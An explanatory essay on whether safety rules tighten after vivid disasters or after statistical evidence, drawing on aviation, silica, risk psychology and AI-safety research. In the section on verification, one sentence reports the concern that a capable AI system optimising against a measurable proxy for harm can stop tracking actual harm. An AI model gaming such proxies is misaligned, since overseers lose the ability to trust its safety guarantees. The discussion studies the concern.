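# Tightening safety rules after salient disasters or on accumulated statistical evidence

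## What are the two ways a safety limit gets tightened?

A safety limit caps a danger at a level that someone has agreed to accept, such as the amount of dust in a factory's air, the hours a pilot may work, or the rate at which a machine may fail. Regulators and companies sometimes tighten these limits so that they permit less risk. They often do so after a salient disaster, a sudden and visible harmful event that draws wide public attention. In other cases they act on accumulated statistical evidence, many separate observations that show a harm only when counted together. People who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much weight to give disasters and how much to give statistical evidence.

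On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop bound for Buffalo, New York, stalled and crashed, killing 50 people (AIN, *NTSB: crew failings led to Colgan crash*, 2010). Congress then required first officers, or co-pilots, to have more flying experience. The minimum rose from 250 flying hours to 1,500, with some reductions for particular kinds of training, according to Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots.

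In March 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, limited breathable crystalline silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs, to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA based the change on decades of research and expected it to save more than 600 lives a year. The old limit dated from 1971, and a federal research institute had recommended 50 micrograms in 1974, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*.

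Silica also had a disaster. In the 1930s a tunnel project in West Virginia killed an estimated 700 workers who drilled through silica-laden rock, but ISHN's *OSHA silica standard* notes that federal dust limits were still decades away. A disaster does not always produce a rule, and the silica limit is an example of tightening on statistical evidence mostly because that evidence finally led to it.

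### Hazard, risk and exposure

Safety engineers distinguish between terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable, such as "hazard" and "risk". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, whereas in the engineering sense silica dust is a hazard even on a day when nobody breathes it.

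There is less agreement on how to combine probability and severity than the definition suggests. The obvious method, multiplying them, can give very different dangers the same score. A plant with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing one person and a plant with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a thousand both have 0.1 expected deaths a year. Counting deaths will reveal the first danger within a few decades but probably won't reveal the second for centuries. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that multiplying can also class an extreme but improbable harm as "minimal risk", and they interpret the AI Act as putting severity first and probability second.

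Probability needs a denominator. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks run, and a rate is the number of harms divided by it. Suppose a small fleet of self-driving cars has this record:

| Year | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 million | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 million | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 million | 2.5 |

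Crashes rose by half in the second year while each mile became safer. In the third year crashes fell and each mile became more dangerous. Someone who had only the crash column would have got the direction wrong both times. (The total still matters to a hospital, and a regulator may reasonably want to limit the total as well as the rate.)

The choice of denominator can also change how risky a system appears. Gasiola and colleagues compare the chance that a single AI interaction causes harm with the chance that at least one does so during a year. If one interaction in a million does harm and people have five million of them a year, the chance of harm is negligible per interaction but above 99% per year. A company that wants a low risk rating has an incentive to quote the per-interaction figure. It also has an incentive to collect little data, because it will then observe few harms and a naive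 estimate will put their probability at zero.

A clean record is informative only in proportion to the exposure it covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of a clean million. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only rates above about three failures per million miles. The paper also notes that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

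Counts of harm leave out some evidence of danger, such as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, including a near miss in which security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low, but it might not have been if other intruders had got in.

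A standing harm is a continuing low-level harm across many people, with no single event to mark it. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". Their main example is OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made worse, since some share of any large population would show the same signs. To find that out, researchers would need a comparison group or data on changes over time.

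### Wrong size and wrong target

People who dislike a rule made after a disaster tend to call it an overreaction, which can mean that the rule is disproportionate or that it is misdirected. A disproportionate rule does too much or too little for the size of the risk, which can be tested by comparing the rule's cost with the risk it removes. A misdirected rule addresses something other than what caused the harm. The test for this is whether the rule would have interrupted the chain of events if it had been in force beforehand.

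The 1,500-hour rule probably would not have prevented the Colgan crash. The captain had 3,379 flying hours and the first officer 2,244, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*, which gave the Senate the facts as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had them. An hours threshold would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit, though the rule also requires a higher grade of licence, which the first officer did not hold. The NTSB blamed the crash on the captain's wrong response to the stick shaker, a device that warns of an approaching stall by shaking the control column. NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) add that both pilots missed the warning signs because their monitoring and workload management had broken down. Fatigue may also have contributed, as The Air Current reports that the NTSB concluded the captain had chronic sleep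 loss.

More targeted measures were available. The captain had failed three flight tests before joining Colgan, passing each after more training. Rosenker recalled that the NTSB had asked in 1995 for airlines to evaluate applicants' experience and skills. AVweb's *Colgan Air, FAA, Lawmakers Respond To NTSB Findings* reported that after the NTSB published its findings, the Federal Aviation Administration said it would soon propose rules on fatigue and training, while Senator Chuck Schumer called for the 1,500-hour minimum.

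The hours rule may still be useful. One pilot told The Air Current about flying with first officers who had 300 or 350 hours, and inexperience could be a real hazard that the crash merely drew attention to. But the evidence for the rule would then have to come from the record of inexperienced crews, because the crew in the crash was experienced.

The dispute over silica was about whether the new limit was proportionate. The Center for Public Integrity's *Forty-two years later, OSHA OKs rule protecting workers from silica* reports that industry groups said the limit would cost far more than OSHA expected, while worker-safety advocates called it long overdue. OSHA put the net benefit at about $7.7 billion a year. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the old limit was the disproportionate one, since it allowed twice as much dust in most workplaces and five times as much in construction and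 shipyards.

The complaints are independent, because a misdirected rule may be cheap and harmless, while a well-aimed one may cost more than it saves. Critics of Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident have made both.

### False alarms and misses

The table shows five crashes in year three and four in year one, on the same mileage. The fleet may have become more dangerous, but chance alone often produces differences of that size. Anyone deciding when to act on such numbers can make a false alarm, which is acting when the risk has not risen, or a miss, which is failing to act when it has.

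Suppose a system normally causes four minor incidents a month, and a hidden fault would double that to eight. Use stays constant, and incidents arrive independently, so the monthly count scatters around its average in the pattern that statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The operator agrees on a trigger rule, a rule fixed in advance about which evidence starts an investigation. These are its error rates for three possible triggers:

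| Period counted | Investigate at | False alarm if nothing has changed | Miss if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 or more incidents | 11% | 31% |
| One month | 9 or more incidents | 2% | 59% |
| Four months | 24 or more incidents | 4% | 6% |

Raising the monthly trigger from seven to nine removes most of the false alarms and nearly doubles the misses. The reason is that the two situations overlap. A healthy system has some bad months and a faulty one has some good months, so wherever the operator draws the line, some months fall on the wrong side of it, and moving the line only trades one kind of mistake for the other. More exposure does reduce both errors, as the last row shows. The price is three more months of possible harm before anyone acts. (An operator who checks the running total every day in the meantime gets extra chances of a false alarm, a problem that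 sequential tests exist to solve.)

Where to draw the line therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same choice for a regulator who has only an uncertain estimate of a harm's probability. A cautious regulator can use the upper end of the plausible range and knowingly overestimate the risk, while one more worried about needless regulation can use the lower end. Using the upper end is easy to defend for a harm as grave as their example, an AI system driving a user to self-harm. For a mild and reversible nuisance, it would lead to many investigations that find nothing.

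This trade-off is most extreme for standing harms. Gomez and colleagues found that a continuous, worldwide harm permanently meets some of their criteria for escalating an incident. People stop responding to an alarm that always sounds, but if the designers exempt such harms, a serious problem is never escalated.

### A prediction, a limit and a check

Both the size and the aim of a rule depend on knowing what went wrong, and the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues also helps with this. It proposes a framework called guaranteed safe AI, in which a system carries a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It may forbid an outcome or cap how many times a year harms of a given size may occur. A verifier checks the system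 against both and produces a proof that it meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

One of their examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the verifier checks each order before the machine runs. If such a machine produced something dangerous, the fault could lie in any of these three parts. The world model might have classed a harmful molecule as harmless. It might have predicted the effect correctly, but the specification covered only human diseases because nobody had thought of crops. Or both might have been sound, but a bug in the verifier let a forbidden order through.

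After any of these, the public would probably demand a stricter specification, such as one that halves the permitted risk. That would help little in the first case, because a model that puts the molecule's danger near zero would still pass it. It wouldn't protect the forgotten crops, because lowering the limit for human disease doesn't extend the specification to cover them. It also wouldn't fix a buggy verifier, and the machine would reject more legitimate medical orders. A stricter limit can add some safety margin when the world model is only slightly off, so it is reasonable to adopt one temporarily while engineers look for the fault.

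Real systems can fail in their specifications, world models or verifiers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation of plain-language rules into formal ones usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof may give false assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measurable proxy for "harm" can stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. They also worry about world models, because if a model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering a thousand steps is guaranteed only about a 37% chance of holding in reality. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) observes that the evidence for verifiers' soundness often consists of testing and review rather than proof.

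The framework remains largely a research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it under guaranteed safety by design. Britain's public research agency ARIA funds a programme on it. But the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme has shifted towards tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read and judge.

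The diagnosis doesn't require formal proofs, because every safety rule rests on a prediction, a limit and a check. OSHA's officials said that the old silica limits did not adequately protect workers. That is a fault in the specification, so tightening the limits was the right repair. The Colgan crash points more towards faults in the checks on how pilots respond to a stall and whether they have slept. To tell such cases apart, investigators need a record of what the people in charge expected as well as what happened. Ammann's programme would build that comparison into running systems, using monitors that test incoming observations against the world model and flag mismatches before they cause damage.

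Sometimes the comparison will reveal no fault. Feakins and colleagues stress that some risk always remains and that someone has to decide whether to accept it. If a specification allows one serious injury per ten million tasks, and one occurs after ten million tasks, the system has performed as agreed. After seeing the injury, people may decide they should never have agreed to that rate. That is a legitimate reason to tighten the specification, but it reflects a change in the risk they will accept, and the estimate of the risk may not have changed.

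## Why do disasters weigh more than statistics?

About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, more than a hundred a day. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, and almost two years later Congress was still working on a law in response. More people die on the roads on an ordinary day, but those deaths have no such effect. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this difference, some better supported than others, and political scientists have added a few more.

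### Memory, dread and sympathy

People rarely have statistics to hand when they judge how common something is. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they remembered, and recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

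People seem to overestimate how often memorable kinds of death occur. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

Later tests have given the availability theory less support. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, most people thought K was more often the first letter of an English word than the third, supposedly because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tried a wider range of letters and did not find the bias that availability predicts. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested the idea on causes of death. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circle predicted their judgements best, and cases they had met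 in the media hardly mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that news coverage makes plane crashes seem common, since few people know anyone who died in one.

The availability explanation also assumes that people are trying to estimate frequency, which they may not be doing. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked motor vehicles first, and their rankings correlated closely with annual deaths. The lay groups could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but they did not base their rankings of "risk" on those estimates.

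To find out what people base their judgments of risk on, Slovic and colleagues had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. They found two clusters. The first, dread, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, covered hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

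Slovic used these clusters to explain why some accidents matter far beyond their death toll. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, yet it brought stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. A train crash that kills many people may change little, since everyone already knows how trains crash. A small accident in a poorly understood system has what Slovic called signal value, because observers take it as a warning of worse to come. (How far they are right to do so depends on what the accident reveals about the system.)

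The two clusters have held up fairly well. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated one of the founding studies with online participants and found much the same structure (*What Makes Risk Acceptable?*, 2016). But the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that these studies average over people, which hides how much individuals differ. He estimated that the characteristics explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in one person's ratings. The expert group also had only 15 members.

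Strong emotion may also make people ignore how likely a harm is. Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" and tested it in a 2002 paper of that name by asking law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the median offer rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for one in 100,000. When the description emphasized how painful and gruesome the cancer was, the median was $100 for both risks.

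Sunstein drew on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked what people would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, the median offer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median offers at the same chances were $7 and $10. Later studies weakened this evidence. The Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated another experiment from that paper, on a kiss from a film star, with several thousand people and did not reproduce the effect. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) traced much of the shock result to the awkwardness of putting a dollar price on something non-monetary. Probability neglect probably occurs after frightening events, but these experiments don't establish how large it is.

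A disaster's victims can also be identified, while the victims of a standing harm often can't. For example, nobody will ever know whose lives OSHA's silica rule saves. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) isolated this difference in a game. Ten players each received $10, and a random draw then took the money from half of them. Players who had kept their money could give some to a player who had lost, known to them only by a number. They gave roughly 60% more when they had already drawn that number than when they were about to draw it, even though they learned nothing about the person either way.

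Later studies have found a smaller effect or none. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) put the average correlation at about 0.05, which is very small. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a well-known follow-up, in which people had given more to one named girl than to a cause described in numbers, and found no difference. The effect also doesn't directly explain safety rules, because a rule passed after a crash cannot save the people who died in it, and the people it will save are as anonymous as the silica workers. Sympathy for known victims may matter mostly through their families, who have a reason to lobby that nobody has for people known only through statistics.

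### Why the danger looked small beforehand

These mechanisms help explain strong reactions after a disaster, but they explain less about why people tolerated the danger until then. An experiment by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), reported in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, explains that better.

Some participants read a description of two options: a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of this group, 64% chose the certain loss, which is slightly better on average. Others got no description. They pressed two buttons as often as they liked to see what each produced, then made one choice that counted. Only 28% of this group chose the certain loss.

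Participants mostly stopped early, after a median of about 15 presses across both buttons. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and the risky button looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen its bad outcome. Participants also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently, so a bad outcome influenced them more if it came late. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled the raw data from many such experiments and confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. The size of the difference varied considerably and was largest when one of the options was safe.

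The certain small loss resembles the cost of a precaution. People who run a hazardous system learn about it by sampling, and as long as the rare event has not occurred, the precaution seems like a waste to them. When the event does occur, it is their most recent experience. The same way of learning can therefore produce neglect before an accident and a strong reaction after it. Of the psychological mechanisms here, this one has the best experimental support, and it fits the Washington collision well.

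### From attention to law

Public fear changes a rule only if someone turns it into a proposal. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called the events that make this possible "focusing events." They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, they affect a particular place or group, and the public learns of them at almost the same time as officials. An agency may know about an ongoing harm for years and can usually decide when, or whether, to raise it, but it loses that advantage when a plane crash is on the evening news.

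A focusing event can change policy without revealing much about the risk. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the public's perception of terrorism but provided little new information about it, since specialists had long considered it a threat. Congress then moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and cities deal with disasters, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Yet emergency management had worked reasonably well that day, in New York and especially at the Pentagon. The failures were in intelligence, immigration control and military planning, and the new department did not absorb the FBI or the CIA. In the terms used for the 1,500-hour pilot rule, the response was misdirected. Birkland thinks it was also harmful, because attention and money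 shifted from floods and hurricanes to terrorism in the years before Hurricane Katrina. He concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the older, better-run FEMA.

Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how alarm can reinforce itself in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Someone who knows little about a danger takes other people's concern as evidence and voices concern too, which the next person counts as further evidence. People with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs speed this up by choosing which events to publicise, and politicians respond to the apparent consensus.

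Kuran and Sunstein's leading example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. A residents' campaign that began in 1978 became national news, the government relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites. They regarded the evidence of harm to the residents' health as weak. But among a few hundred households, only a large increase in a rare disease would be detectable, so weak evidence is a shaky basis for calling the response excessive. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can spread a true belief, and their theory shows only that widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger, not that the danger is small.

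These explanations treat politicians as carried along by events. The political scientist Moshe Maor at first took a similar view. In *Policy overreaction* (2012), he attributed excessive responses to overconfidence, the tendency to trust one's own intuitions too much. Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017), in *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, later argued that leaders sometimes overreact or underreact on purpose. A government may adopt an overwhelming measure to restore confidence within days, change the terms of a debate, protect domestic firms or appear as a leader abroad. One of their examples is France's ban on horizontal drilling for shale gas, which followed mass protests. They also call Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima a classic case of a response to a focusing event. Deliberate underreaction can be just as useful to politicians.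 Mixtures of drug residues in rivers and lakes threaten aquatic life and perhaps human health, but few voters have asked for limits, so a politician gains little by imposing them.

A calculated overreaction is hard to tell from an honest mistake. Maor, Tosun and Jordan suggest inferring intent when a government commits large resources, regards its own response as overwhelming and carries it out as planned. But a leader who had simply misjudged the risk might also spend heavily and follow through. Only the second criterion separates the two cases, and it requires evidence of what the leader privately believed. The distinction matters in practice because better risk estimates won't correct a response that wasn't based on a risk estimate.

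Politicians also have a reason to neglect prevention, because successful prevention looks like wasted money. If a levee holds, or a flood never comes, nobody can point to the houses that would have flooded. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election results with federal disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although it estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 of later damage. Birkland's example of this neglect is Project Impact, a FEMA program of the late 1990s that helped communities reduce damage from future disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in 2001, saying it had little value, and its defenders had hardly any evaluation data to counter that claim.

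### The collision over the Potomac

The airliner in the Washington collision was American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, operated by the regional carrier PSA. It was about to land on runway 33 when it struck an army Black Hawk at about 278 feet. The collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

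The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank, opposite the airport. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, shows that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling, directly above the shoreline, would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller further out over the water, and the chart set no limit on how far out a pilot could fly. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the airliner in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. The airliner's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

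Many people had recorded close calls there. The table gives the main records that the NTSB examined.

| Record | Who held it | Encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme run with the aviation regulator | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, 2013–2024 | The regulator | 90 close calls |
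| Controllers' voluntary reports, 2011–2023 | The regulator | 26 close calls |
| Radar data, October 2021 to December 2024 | The regulator and the data-sharing programme | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
| Automated risk flags, June 2022 to May 2025 | The regulator | 874 flagged encounters |
| Army near-miss reports, 2019–2025 | The army | None |

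The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs air traffic control. Some of the reports probably describe the same events, and the radar counts include cases in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it. The 85 closest radar encounters came from 944,179 flights, or about one in 11,000. (The board's report prints this share as 0.004%, but its own totals give 0.009%.)

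Before the collision, nobody had used radar data to count how often helicopters came near airliners or flew too high, although the FAA had the aircraft's positions. A later analysis found that about half of the 523 flights through the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude ceiling at least once.

One measure that was easy to compare across airports missed the danger near Reagan National, where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Between 2020 and 2025, it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But designers had suppressed these orders below about 900 feet on descent, to avoid needless ones near the ground, and Route 4 crossed the approach well below that height. A milder warning does work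 lower down, but the shared data from about half of the airliners using the airport did not include it.

No organisation outside the FAA could have filled the gap. The army did not take part in the data-sharing programme. It also did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, although a defence department policy required it to. An army official testified that requests for funding had failed. PSA had its pilots' reports but no access to the radar data. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

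FAA software compared aircraft paths and flagged risky encounters for human review. Reviewers mostly checked whether anybody had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 flagged encounters as a near midair collision. The FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, so reviewers' judgements could differ and nobody could follow the trend.

Controllers had identified this spot as a hazard long before the crash, though hindsight makes it easier to pick out the 90 close calls in their mandatory reports from the 172,518 reports about the airport's airspace. After a near miss at the spot in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 inland. The NTSB could find no record of a reply, though one member of the group remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government.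 In 2022 the group asked for a warning on the helicopter chart at three "hotspots", including the one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office declined because its specification reserved hotspots for hazards on the ground. FAA rules also required a review of the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not document any for Washington.

But the tower's daily experience suggested that leaving separation to the pilots was safe, because it had worked tens of thousands of times. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the Senate testimony of the board's chairwoman, describes a "make it work" attitude among controllers and a gradual drift away from the formal rules. One army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before seeing it, if he knew it was far away. Alarms had also become less effective as warnings.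 Homendy cites an earlier study of 22 other air traffic facilities, which estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts to controllers were a nuisance. At Reagan National, such alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the crash. When the real one came, the controller queried the helicopter within about six seconds, and its instructor again said that he could see the airliner.

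The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA, which had placed the route too close to a runway approach, failed to review the route or the available data, failed to act on recommendations, and relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload of a tower team that had combined two control positions, and the army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. In one of its 50 new recommendations, it asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would have addressed the failure to count them.

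The FAA made the quickest changes. It restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the crash, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts and banned the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. By January 2026 it had removed the rest of Route 4 and all of Route 6, and redrawn several zones to keep helicopters away from airliners. Any of the changes to Route 4 would have prevented this collision, and the measures were close to what the controllers had asked for after 2013.

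Equipment rules are taking longer to change. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry a receiver that shows the pilot where other aircraft are (ADS-B In). The NTSB had long recommended such receivers. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied to one of those recommendations that its existing requirements were adequate. The board's simulation suggests that a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The actual warning came about 20 seconds before impact and did not indicate where to look. At the board's hearing after the crash, an FAA official supported requiring the receivers.

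Congress took up the idea in the ROTOR Act. The House and Senate still had competing versions in July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Four committees agreed on a final text in December (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). It sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In and provides for reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The bill was still awaiting a vote on 7 December (Scripps News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*).

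### What death counts leave out

Public concern can differ from death counts for good reasons. Slovic argued that lay people's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out.

One reason is the potential for catastrophe. A short record of deaths is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, so it is reasonable to worry about a reactor more than its past death toll suggests. It is less clear that a hundred deaths in one accident are worse than a hundred deaths in separate accidents. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked people in London about safety on the Underground and on the roads. They found little support for spending more to prevent deaths merely because they would happen in one large accident. But people valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly than preventing one on the roads,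 apparently because passengers have so little control there.

That second result concerns consent. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody imposes them. Later researchers disputed the figure, but the distinction is reasonable and applies to flight 5342. Its passengers could not have agreed to share a narrow corridor with helicopters at night, because they had no way of knowing about it. Even the airline's pilots were poorly informed. The NTSB interviewed four PSA pilots based in Washington. Two had never heard of the helicopter routes, and the only one who knew them in detail had previously flown there for the military.

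Disasters can also affect trust in institutions. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked students how various news items about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news had a larger effect than good news. Whether or not that asymmetry is fair, an accident can reveal something about an institution that a death count can't. The Washington investigation found that the FAA had missed required reviews and rejected warnings about the exact location of the accident. Those failures could have left dangers at other airports, so people who became more worried about flying in general had some reason to be.

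These arguments justify some of the extra attention that disasters get, but they don't justify neglecting ongoing harms. Workers who breathed silica dust had little control over it, often had little choice of job, and depended on a regulator that took decades to tighten the exposure limit. Their case for protection on grounds of consent and trust was at least as strong as that of the passengers on flight 5342.

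## What do disasters do to the rules that follow them?

Mass shootings in the United States offer an unusually good way to measure how a disaster affects legislation. They are sudden, and nobody can predict which state will have the next one. Because state legislatures write most of the country's gun law, the states without a shooting show roughly what would have happened in the affected states anyway.

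### Gun laws after mass shootings

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) tested whether the number of gun bills rose more in states that had had a mass shooting the year before than in other states over the same period. It used 20,409 bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, and 169 mass shootings that each killed at least four people and had no connection with gangs, other crime or a family dispute.

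Each shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3%. Shootings with more television coverage were also followed by more bills, but the deadliest shootings get the most coverage, so the data can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of deaths.

This is a large response to a small share of gun homicides. In slides made after the paper came out, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths in public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, against 341,112 in other gun homicides. They estimate that one death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills about as much as 125 ordinary gun homicides did.

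A death in a mass shooting probably does have many times the effect of an ordinary homicide, but the figure of 125 is very uncertain. An earlier draft put it at 66, according to Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*. The ratio's denominator is the estimated effect of ordinary homicides, which is close to zero and has a wide margin of error, so a small change in that estimate can change the ratio greatly. If the effect were at the top of its 95% confidence interval, the ratio would fall below 20.

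Only about one bill in six became law. To determine whether each law tightened or loosened gun restrictions, the researchers had two people read a summary of it without knowing its state, its year or the study's purpose. The readers agreed on a clear direction for only 37% of the laws, and the analysis uses those.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* reports that Republican-controlled legislatures enacted about 120% more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. The study found no significant change in laws tightening restrictions under either party. Its readers had agreed on about 1,200 laws in 25 years, or roughly one per state per year, so more than doubling the loosening laws means roughly one extra law.

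The laws that loosened gun restrictions were a response to the shootings, based on a different theory of what causes them. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state let teachers carry guns, and a Republican legislator argued that this would allow "the good guys to stop the bad". People who attribute shootings to easy access to guns and people who attribute them to victims being unarmed can both take the same event as proof.

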